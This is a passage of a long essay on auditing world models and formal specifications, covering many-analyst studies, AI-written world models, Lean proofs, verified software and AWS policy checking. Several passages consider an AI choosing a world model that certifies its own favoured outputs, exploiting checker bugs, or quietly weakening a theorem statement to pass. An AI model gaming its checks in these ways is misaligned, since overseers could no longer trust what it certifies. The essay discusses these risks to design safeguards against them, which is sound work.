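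Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find the causes of such a spread. They gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted their plans before running their models and were promised authorship whatever they found. About a quarter of the 1,253 resulting estimates showed a significant reduction in support, 16.9% showed a significant increase, and the rest showed no clear effect. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each of two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89 conclusions. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data.

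Breznau and colleagues then catalogued the teams' choices and tested whether the 107 most common ones predicted the results. Research design choices explained 2.6% of the variance, and the researchers' own characteristics at most 1.2%. The remaining 95.2% was unexplained, as was 82.4% of the variance between teams.

Every number followed from a team's code, but knowing a team's main choices was almost no help in predicting its result. The catalogue missed some decisions that Breznau and colleagues describe as "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions". Combinations of choices probably matter too. In a simulation of 2,304 possible models, 23 known choices explained only about 16% of the variance. An auditor who checks a model's assumptions one by one may therefore find each reasonable and still have little idea what result the model will produce.

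In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, not one, because the data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for policies, from health care to pensions. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's objection makes the spread less alarming for social science, but not for safety specifications, which also start as a sentence in ordinary language. For example, "the line must not overheat" can refer to the temperature of the hottest metre or the average along the line, at any moment or over a whole hour.

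A later paper, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reports more reassuring results. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. The battery's two engineers also reach the same conclusion about most schedules, because their models give different verdicts only for currents between 853 and 978 amperes.

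### A discount rate that everyone can read

In climate economics, a single visible number can decide the verdict. Economists who compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage this prevents later use a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

today. Suppose a programme costs $100 billion now and prevents $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At a rate of 1.4%, the prevented damage is worth $249 billion today, so the programme is worthwhile. At 4.1%, it is worth $18 billion, and the programme looks like a waste of money. The verdict changes at about 2.3%.

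Both rates follow from values that prominent economists have defended. A standard formula for the discount rate is r = δ + ηg, where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is how much less people's welfare counts merely because it comes later. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1% for δ and 1 for η, which gives 1.4% if consumption grows by 1.3% a year. In 2007, William Nordhaus used 1.5% and 2, which gives 4.1% with the same growth.

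Later data will show whether the growth forecast was right, but they cannot show whether δ was. Stern argued that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, and kept δ above zero only because humanity might die out. Nordhaus chose values that together match the returns people earn on investments. More data on those returns would not settle the disagreement, which is partly about whether the rate should express a moral judgment or describe how people behave.

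In the battery model, a reviewer can make the certificate safer by using a wider range of heating numbers, though this wastes capacity. No discount rate is cautious for everyone, because a low rate protects people in the next century but harms people alive now, and a high rate does the reverse. Accepting only programmes that pass at both rates would favour doing nothing, which also harms some people.

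### AI analysts with the same data

If an AI system writes the world model, the AI makes the modeling choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents, running on two versions of Anthropic's Claude, ten years of trading data on a large American stock fund and asked each to estimate six yearly trends.

The middle half of the agents' estimates of the trend in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. If a share's price doubles while the same number of shares changes hands, dollar volume doubles but share volume stays the same. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. An auditor who knows about this choice can understand nearly all of the disagreement about volume. However, the most influential choice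 explained only 17% of the variance in estimates of the trend in market efficiency.

Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, but largely because they imitated those reports. The agents had also tried fewer approaches than human researchers with a similar task, and each version of Claude had its own favourite measures. If an operator asks ten copies of the same AI for a battery model and gets ten similar ones, the similarity may therefore reflect the AI's habits more than the facts about the power line.

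In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) removed one source of ambiguity by telling their AI analysts exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran four language models about 5,000 times on three datasets, including the one on red cards. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still disagreed, and in one dataset they disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

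Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and others to search for analyses supporting it. The share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs by analysts told to find support, but the instructions also shifted the results of the runs it approved. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

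The choice among defensible models is a problem for structural audits if the AI that proposes outputs also writes the world model. The AI could choose the model that certifies its highest-scoring schedules, and a reviewer who judged each assumption separately would find nothing to reject. One safeguard is to finalize the model before anyone computes which outputs it would certify, as Breznau and colleagues did when they collected the teams' plans before the teams ran their models.

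### World models by five language models

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, by Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, tests AI-written world models directly on a benchmark of 44 scenarios. Ten are toy cases with hand-written models, included to test the scoring method. The other 34 are simple games, everyday decisions about things like scarce resources, and situations that depend on local customs. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turned descriptions of these into formal games with explicit players, states, actions and probabilities.

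A mechanical check tested whether each model ran and was consistent. A semantic checklist covered whether the model included the elements the researchers expected and whether it made assumptions the description didn't support.

A structural comparison measured how closely the model matched a reference. For the games, the researchers had written a complete reference model. A program paired up players, states and actions regardless of their names, followed both models for up to three steps and compared what could happen. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the AI's model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the AI's structure that the reference also contains. The score combines them:

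F1 = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

In a simplified example, a model that reproduces 8 of the reference's 10 transitions and adds 32 others has a coverage of 80%, a precision of 20% and a score of 0.32.

| Scenarios | Passed the mechanical check | Mean structural score | Passed the semantic checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 134 of 135 | 0.366 | 135 of 135 |
| Everyday decisions | 104 of 135 | 0.432 | 105 of 135 |
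| Local customs | 125 of 140 | 0.553 | At least 133 of 140 |

The structural scores for games aren't comparable with the others, which are based on a cruder checklist of expected features. Only 107 models of everyday decisions ran well enough to be worth checking for meaning, so nearly all of those passed the checklist too.

Only 28 of the 134 valid game models matched the reference exactly, and the median score was 0.178. Most errors were additions. Claude Opus 5 produced 27 valid game models but had the lowest mean score, 0.171. In a bidding game, it added bids that the scenario ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. A planning program using this model would evaluate strategies that don't exist in the game.

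In the everyday decisions, four of the five language models mostly made the opposite error, leaving out expected elements. The language models also disagreed about whether chance played any part. In the 11 scenarios where both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid formal models, Claude Opus 5 included random events in 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1. A verifier would have to account for several possible outcomes in one formal model where the other allows only one.

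Djaffal and colleagues also compared descriptions with and without the name of a country. Naming the country changed the average semantic score by no more than 0.019 for any language model. The structural score fell for three of the four language models tested both ways, by as much as 0.144. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. For a version set in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. For a version set among Native Americans in the United States, its model took the same complaint through a chain of 16 states.

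These comparisons used one model per condition, and a language model can give different answers to the same description. In the games, Djaffal and colleagues sent each prompt three times, with settings meant to minimize randomness. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference every time. The complaint scenario therefore shows how much a formalization can vary, but is weak evidence that the country caused the difference. Djaffal and colleagues don't call the differences bias, because people have not yet judged whether they are justified.

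Two valid models can divide the same events into different states, so the low scores in the games don't mean that most of the models were wrong. Three of the ten hand-written toy models scored only 0.68 to 0.78 for this kind of reason. With a looser matching method, the average scores for the AI-written games ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across the five language models, instead of 0.17 to 0.50. Scores also depended more on the game than on the language model. When all five language models depart from the reference for the same game, the game's description may allow several reasonable formalizations.

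Human annotation would help to separate these from mistakes. The researchers plan to have people mark, from the description alone, what a model must include, may include and must not include. Until then, the semantic results rest on criteria that the researchers chose in advance and a program applied. An auditor would also want to know how often the structural differences change a verdict, but Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure their effect on plans. The experiment does establish that the mechanical check hardly narrows the choice of model, since it passed 134 game models that differed widely.

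### What changes when somebody states the rules

AI systems write much better models when people have already made most of the choices. Schwoebel and colleagues listed the variables and actions of three small simulated worlds (a software project, an orchard that several people harvest, and a triage queue) and stated the rules of each in plain language. A fairly small language model then wrote one program for each world. The programs matched hand-written reference programs exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps each. When a language model instead predicted each next state directly from the same rules, it completed none of the 24 runs without an error.

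The 24 successes come from only three programs, so they are weaker evidence of the language model's reliability than they seem. But they do show that a correct program avoids the errors that build up in step-by-step prediction.

The difference from the game benchmark comes mainly from what the AI had to decide. In the simulated worlds, people supplied the variables, the starting state and the allowed actions, and the AI wrote only the function that turns one state into the next. In the software project, for example, one rule adds a bug for every four units of accumulated "debt", rounded down. Nobody could guess that rule, but once someone states it, each state has exactly one correct successor. In the game benchmark, the AI also had to decide what counts as a state. Even complete rules for an auction, for example, don't determine whether to represent a tie as one state or sixteen.

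The stated rules can still be wrong. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the specification and to perception, the step that turns observations into values for the variables. For the battery, an AI could probably turn the heating formula into code without a mistake, but the engineers would still disagree over 45 and 55.

In *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), AI agents filled more of the gaps themselves. One agent searched the web for missing background knowledge, another wrote the model, and two more tested it and sent back the faults they found. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old language model, 93.1% of the resulting planning models ran, compared with 45.5% when the language model worked alone. Agreement with the reference models rose from 38.5% to 75.4%. It was lower for the conditions under which an action is possible (63.7%) and for the action's effects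 (68.2%), and these two parts determine what a certified plan can do.

In a set of 18 simulated environments, the agents' models predicted the next state correctly 91.7% of the time when the available actions were a short list, such as "push left or right", but only 35.8% of the time when actions could take any value in a range, such as a battery's current. In a set of generated text games, every game contained the required objects and 90% ran, but a player could win only about 15% of them.

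Hu and colleagues also tracked how the errors changed as the agents repaired their models. Errors in early versions were mostly superficial, such as a function with the wrong number of inputs, while those in later versions were mostly wrong descriptions of the environment's behaviour. So automatic testing can remove the faults a human reviewer would notice at a glance and leave the ones that take knowledge of the subject to notice. Each fact an agent finds through web search also becomes an assumption that the original description never stated, so the auditor needs a list of these assumptions.

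### Facts, defensible options and values

An auditor who disagrees with a modelling assumption needs to know what could settle the disagreement.

| Kind of choice | In the battery model | In climate economics | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is right | The highest heating number in the valley | Future growth in consumption | Measurement, or a rule somebody has stated |
| Several options are defensible | One temperature for the whole line, or one for each span | Damage by country or by region | Often nothing, but the auditor can compare the verdicts |
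| The choice expresses a value | How much capacity to give up to avoid one damaged wire | How much the welfare of later generations counts | A decision by people with the authority to make it |

When one answer is right, reviewers should reject the others, even if they come from a careful expert. For example, GPT-4's household model, which Guan and colleagues corrected, wrongly let a robot pick up an object with something stacked on top of it. When several options are defensible, it is more useful to check whether the output would pass under each of them than to demand a single correct model. When the choice depends on values, an engineer can calculate the consequences of each option but has no special right to choose between them.

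Sorting choices in this way also takes judgment, and people can get it wrong. In the red-card experiment, some teams adjusted for a player's club and league, which looked like a defensible choice of method until the teams discussed their results. It was at least partly a mistake, because the data gave each player's club and league at the time of collection, while the red cards covered a whole career. If a player had moved from Spain to England, the adjustment could assign his Spanish red cards to the English league.

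Choices that seem factual can also involve value judgments. The range of heating numbers depends partly on measurement, but someone must also decide which rare cases to leave out, since no range covers them all. Suppose measurements show that the number stays below 50 in 99.9% of hours and below 55 in 99.99%. Choosing 50 instead of 55 means accepting about nine hours a year outside the range rather than one. Measurements alone can't determine whether avoiding those eight hours is worth the extra capacity. An auditor should therefore ask for the percentages and the reason for the cut-off, not only whether 50 is "correct".

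### Whether a written choice is easier to contest

The argument over clubs and leagues suggests that writing choices down helps, because it let the teams locate a problem more precisely than they could have from 29 verbal opinions about referees. The leader of one team reran the analysis, noticed that adjusting for club and league might explain why some teams had found no significant effect, and told the others. The organizers then asked ten teams to rerun their models without those adjustments and let each decide whether to change its final version.

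The immigration experiment led to a similar dispute. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used the experiment's records to argue that researchers' views on immigration had influenced their results. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduced the numbers and traced the association to a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Critics could find the error because they had the data and code, but Borjas and Breznau had published their paper without noticing it.

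Analytical choices often go unnoticed even when they are written down. Gao and Xiao took ten published studies with available data and code and had AI agents list the alternatives to each analytical choice. Another agent judged which alternatives were valid before anyone knew their results. The agents ran 1,755 versions. Some conclusions held in every valid version, while others depended on individual choices, and the published articles mostly didn't discuss the choices most able to overturn their conclusions. Five of the ten articles described their results as robust, but their own data didn't support this. In three, the agent judged the article's own main choice to be invalid. An AI's verdict on validity is also open to dispute, but reviewers can use it to decide which choices to examine.

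Reviewers of world models could use the same method. If the battery model has four disputed assumptions with three defensible values each, there are 3⁴ = 81 versions. Checking a year's 8,760 schedules under all of them takes about 17 million short calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds. If 95% of the schedules get the same verdict in every version, the engineers need to argue only about the assumptions that affect the other 5%. Time and money are unlikely to be the obstacle, since Gao and Xiao's agents needed hours and tens of dollars for each study.

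The comparison can include only the alternatives that somebody lists. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts' work did not fit the checklist prepared for them, and that at least one of these changed a conclusion. Similarly, the 81 battery versions could all agree because they leave out the trees.

The method shows what depends on a value judgment, but not which judgment to make. Readers who see discount rates of 1.4% and 4.1% may not realize that the lower rate makes the prevented damage worth almost fourteen times as much. They can see what they are arguing about if they are told that the programme is worthwhile at any rate below 2.3%. They may never agree, and somebody will have to pick a rate. If nobody objects to the default, the person who entered it will have made that choice.

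An operator who reviews the battery's schedules one at a time also weighs possible damage to the wire against lost capacity, but never has to state the trade-off and may make a different one on a busy Friday than on a quiet Monday. A written limit applies the same trade-off every day, and the neighbours, the grid company and the battery's owner can all see what it is.

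## Audited specifications in use in mathematics, software and company rules

Mathematicians, programmers and some companies already divide the work as proposed for guaranteed safe AI. People check a statement, and a program checks whatever is supposed to satisfy it. This approach suits mathematics best, because a theorem doesn't depend on physical conditions or people's behaviour.

### What a reader still checks in a computer-checked proof

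Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what such code establishes. Software can check whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only accepted axioms, and whether a second, separately written checker agrees, but a reader has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

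The post gives an example of a mismatch. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but this attempt to state it is about Lean's natural numbers:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement.

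Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists several from an audit of five sets of formal problems. Some statements had contradictory conditions, such as x being both above 5 and below 3. No such x exists, so any conclusion follows. Other statements were wrong because they subtracted Lean's natural numbers, for which 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose an engineer specifies that the battery never runs empty by requiring the stored energy minus the planned discharge to be at least 0, with both as natural numbers. Every schedule then passes, including one that takes 5 megawatt-hours out of a battery that holds 3.

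Misstated theorems are common in these problem sets. ProofNet pairs 371 undergraduate exercises with formal versions, and *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in the published Lean 4 versions of 118 of them (31.8%). *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and found 16 statements that could not be proved as written because of slips such as missing brackets, and others that were simpler than the original problems. Researchers were still reporting new errors in miniF2F in April 2025, although it appeared in 2021, according to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025). Mathematicians probably read the statement of a famous theorem more carefully than an exercise, but reviewers also missed mistakes in the formalized papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

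An unprovable statement eventually attracts attention, because every program fails on it. A statement that is too easy looks like a success.

Of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who hears that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that nobody had done so systematically. On the other hand, none of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign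 error had Lean code.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, using the same questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

### Long definitions behind a short statement

A correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits in two lines and needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic's AI produced a proof in Lean that is 13 million lines long. Xena describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Checking the proof by machine takes a lot of computing, but a person needs to read little more than the two-line statement.

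Other theorems need thousands of lines of definitions before they can be stated. To state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, one team needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib, Lean's human-checked library, doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of most of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and regards the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

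A proof of the classification of finite simple groups is reasonable but limited evidence that its definitions are correct. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If somebody defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would leave the theorem provable. A successful safety proof doesn't give similar reassurance that a world model has no omissions, because leaving out a danger makes safety easier to prove.

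Definitions take less work per theorem to audit when many theorems share them. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, and the Lean community declared full confidence in it the same month. According to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the code depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The reviewers didn't have to audit thousands of new definitions, because others had already checked the library. In the break-even formula, the library is the audited model, the theorems are its outputs, and the avoided auditing is the saving.

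The checker can also be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner, a Lean developer, has not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. The developers' first defence is to run several separately written checkers on the same proof. Breitner has also written a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends the simpler precaution of keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and comparing each finished proof with them. An AI that quietly weakened a statement to prove it would then fail the comparison.

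### Five experts and the Yang–Mills theorem

In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The proof also came in a Lean version, so the committee could let a computer check the individual steps. The members concentrated on whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

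By 25 November the committee had finished with the first submission. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it didn't establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. A statement of the form "there is a theory with these properties" can be true because some other theory has them, and a proof checker will still accept the proof. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

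This is good evidence that a structural audit can work. The experts found a weakness that no proof checker would have reported, and they could correct it without starting again. But the audit took leading specialists in this theory, and few organizations could assemble such a group for each new model. Readers of an announcement have even less information. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that when OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the published material narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not.

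Mathematicians also avoid the hardest part of auditing a world model, which is judging whether the model covers the world. In the chain W ⊆ M ⊆ G ⊆ H, a theorem of pure mathematics has no W, so the audit is complete once they confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. A theorem also doesn't need revising when the world changes, as a world model might after a housing estate is built. And the AI has to prove a statement that somebody else chose, whereas the battery's AI can search thousands of schedules for one that benefits from a gap in the model.

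### Verified software and the code around it

Software depends on things outside the proof, but people built and documented most of them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved them correct. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to act as one, for example by keeping identical copies of the same data, and its programmers easily overlook rare sequences of messages and crashes. Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

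Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the users. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The proofs relied on all of these being correct. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such errors are common even in mature distributed systems without proofs.

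A proof might assume that a message arrives either whole or not at all. If the connecting code cuts off long messages, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. In the terms used for world models, this is a failure of W ⊆ M, since the real system does something the model rules out. A weak specification is a failure of G ⊆ H. A broken tool can report M ⊆ G as proved when it isn't.

These are only the 16 bugs that one team found, so they don't show how many remained or what share of all faults lies in the connecting code. But they suggest where a reviewer should look first. Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit for testing the assumptions, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A structural audit that lists the assumptions and tests each one against the running system would probably have done better than reading alone.

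The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, is one of the best-known pieces of verified software. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires. They stated that the proof assumes the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the system and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors by comparing the machine code with the C code. The functional proof doesn't cover timing, so an attacker may still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

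A list of assumptions like this is an advantage over unverified software, whose developers rarely write down what they depend on. A company that puts seL4 in a medical device can ask about each assumption separately, but somebody has to know whether it holds. The Meltdown attack, published in 2018, used a flaw in many processors to read memory that programs were not supposed to reach. The proof openly assumed correct hardware, but almost nobody had known that this assumption was false for those processors.

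The abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, so reading it instead of the code saves much less reading than checking the statement of Fermat's theorem instead of its proof. The specification is easier to reason about because it omits details such as how the code stores its lists, but it still takes more than an afternoon to read. The seL4 researchers reduced this burden by proving shorter security properties from the specification, for example that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change. A reader who cares mainly about security can start with those properties. Builders of world models could likewise prove a few plain consequences of a long model and show those to the reviewers.

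AI has made verified software much easier to produce. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The converted program passed the test suite. The AI also proved, in a theorem that takes only three lines to state, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte (1,024³ bytes) with this program and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level.

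Anyone who uses compressed files can judge that requirement, but a useless program can easily satisfy it. For example, a program that leaves the data unchanged in both directions would pass. The theorem also doesn't require that other programs can read the compressed files, or restrict what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor didn't make, which is what an attacker would send. The test suite helps with ordinary use, and programmers can add a theorem for each missing requirement, but someone has to think of the requirement first.

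In another talk, de Moura describes a larger project, Signal Shot, which was announced in April 2026 and aims to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its implementation in the programming language Rust. More than 100 million people use Signal. Signal Shot's reviewers will need a threat model as well as a description of the code, as will reviewers of ARIA's programme now that it has turned to cybersecurity.

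### Company policies turned into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that checks an AI's answers against a company's written rules. In AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the example is an AI assistant that tells customers whether they qualify for a mortgage. The service, called Automated Reasoning checks, works in four steps:

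1. An employee uploads the policy document, which can be about 100 pages long, and describes how the company will use it.
2. The service translates the document into logic. It creates *variables* such as the down payment and the credit score, *types* such as "insured" and "conventional" mortgage, and numbered *rules* that connect them.
3. The employee reviews the result, mostly through examples. The service generates scenarios, and the employee marks each one as possible or impossible. The employee can also enter questions with sample answers and record what the verdict should be.
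4. In use, the service translates each of the assistant's answers into logic and tests it against the rules. An answer is *valid* if it follows from them, *invalid* if it contradicts them, and *satisfiable* if it could be true or false depending on facts that nobody has stated.

If the assistant tells a customer "you qualify" without knowing the customer's credit score, the verdict would normally be "satisfiable". The company can then have the assistant rewrite the answer, perhaps as a question about the score.

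Translation errors can enter at two points. The first is the translation of the document. Suppose a bank's policy states that applicants need a credit score of at least 650 and a down payment of 10% unless the mortgage is insured. The sentence has two readings:

(score ≥ 650 and down payment ≥ 10%) or insured

score ≥ 650 and (down payment ≥ 10% or insured)

An applicant with an insured mortgage and a score of 600 qualifies under the first reading but not under the second. A loan officer who sees that applicant in a generated scenario will probably know whether the applicant should qualify without reading any formula, which is the advantage of example-based tools for temporal logic. If no scenario or test covers the case, the wrong reading may go into use, and the service will then confirm every such mistaken approval.

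The second point is the translation of each answer. Suppose a bank counts only the applicant's own money toward the down payment, and a customer writes, "I can put down a tenth of the price, and my brother is lending me half of that". The assistant replies that the customer qualifies. If the service records a down payment of 10%, the logic correctly finds the answer valid, although the bank would refuse the loan. Reading the rules would not reveal this fault, because the rules are right. The battery's schedules don't need translation because they are already numbers.

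A company therefore has to combine a structural audit of the rules with a sampling audit of the translations.

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", so 99% is the best case. Its announcement doesn't define accuracy, describe the test or give the number of errors. Even at 99%, a service that checks 10,000 answers a month would give about 100 wrong verdicts.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, describes a system that has language models translate the same statement several times and compares the translations for equivalent meaning. The paper reports soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never declares a statement valid when it isn't. For a safety check, this is the more important error to avoid. But soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers the system fails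 to confirm. A checker that confirms only five of every hundred correct answers and never confirms a wrong one has perfect soundness but little practical use. Repeated translation also protects less against a misreading that is likely each time, such as overlooking the brother's loan.

Rewriting rejected answers can weaken the check as well. Suppose the assistant keeps giving a wrong answer in slightly different words, and each version has a 1% chance of passing because of a faulty translation. After ten versions, the chance that one has passed is almost 10%. The feedback should normally lead to a correct answer sooner, but a company should still limit the number of attempts and pass unresolved cases to a person.

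AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two tools, added in June 2026, for repairing policies. With the first, an employee supplies tests in ordinary language, and the system works out how to change the policy so that it passes. The second rewrites the descriptions of variables and types to reduce ambiguous translations. A clearer description of "down payment", for example, could specify that borrowed money doesn't count. AWS acknowledges in the same announcement that the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined.

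Both tools make re-auditing less work, but they also change the text that people have audited. Suppose a test requires the bank to refuse an insured mortgage to an applicant with a score of 600. The system could pass the test by correcting the misplaced brackets, or by adding a rule that refuses insured applicants with a score of exactly 600. With the added rule, the bank would still wrongly accept an applicant with a score of 610. An employee can catch this by reading the changed rules, or by holding back some tests and running them only after the repair.

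The earlier announcement also describes a project with the consulting firm PwC, in which the service checks whether AI-written plans for dealing with power cuts comply with a utility's policies. PwC calls the service a breakthrough, but it is AWS's launch partner and so not an independent judge. Neither announcement reports how many faults customers have found in their rules after putting them into use.

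### Length, stability and where the faults were

| | Mathematics | Software | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that people check | Two lines for Fermat's theorem, over 10,000 for the Hodge conjecture | Three lines for zlib's theorem, 4,900 for seL4, plus the assumptions | Rules from up to about 100 pages, plus a sample of translated answers |
| What it certifies | One theorem, whose proof may have millions of lines | Every run of one version of the program | Every answer until the policy changes |
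| What can make the text outdated | Almost nothing, though Lean itself changes | New code, hardware or ways of using the program | Any decision by the company or its regulator |
| Where faults appeared or can enter | Statements, definitions and descriptions of what was proved | Connecting code, specifications and tools | Translation of the document and of each answer |

The audits save labour for different reasons. In mathematics, one statement usually certifies one result, so the audit is worthwhile only because reading the statement takes much less time than reading the proof. A company's rules can be longer than any answer they certify, so auditing them is worthwhile only because the assistant gives thousands of answers. Software can benefit in both ways. The zlib theorem is short and covers every file anybody compresses with that version.

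Even a theorem needs some maintenance. Artificial Wasteland reports that two of its 26 files no longer compiled with the newest release of Lean, and that eight theorems in the others listed an additional axiom, although the theorems' meaning had not changed. A bank that changes its lending rules every quarter has more to do, because somebody has to translate and review the changes each time. AWS lets customers save their tests and run them again after every change. These tests can show that an old case now gets a different verdict, but they can't test a condition that first appeared in the new policy.

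A battery's world model shares features with specifications in mathematics, software and company rules. Its formula is as short as many theorem statements, and it is used to certify thousands of schedules. Its weak points are likely to be where the verified part interacts with unverified forecasts, sensors and equipment, similar to those Fonseca and colleagues found in software.

Mathematicians can check a formal definition against a textbook, and a bank can settle the argument over "unless" by deciding what its policy means. The battery's reviewers have a further disadvantage because engineers who disagree about the heating number in the valley have to measure it there, preferably in hot, windless afternoon conditions.

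## Openly inspected models that misled the people who relied on them

Investors, regulators and governments have relied for decades on models that outsiders could read, and some of these models failed badly after experts had examined them. The lessons of each case depend on who could inspect the model, what reviewers caught and missed, and whether the fault was a wrong number, a disputable assumption or an omission.

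### One correlation in the ratings of mortgage securities

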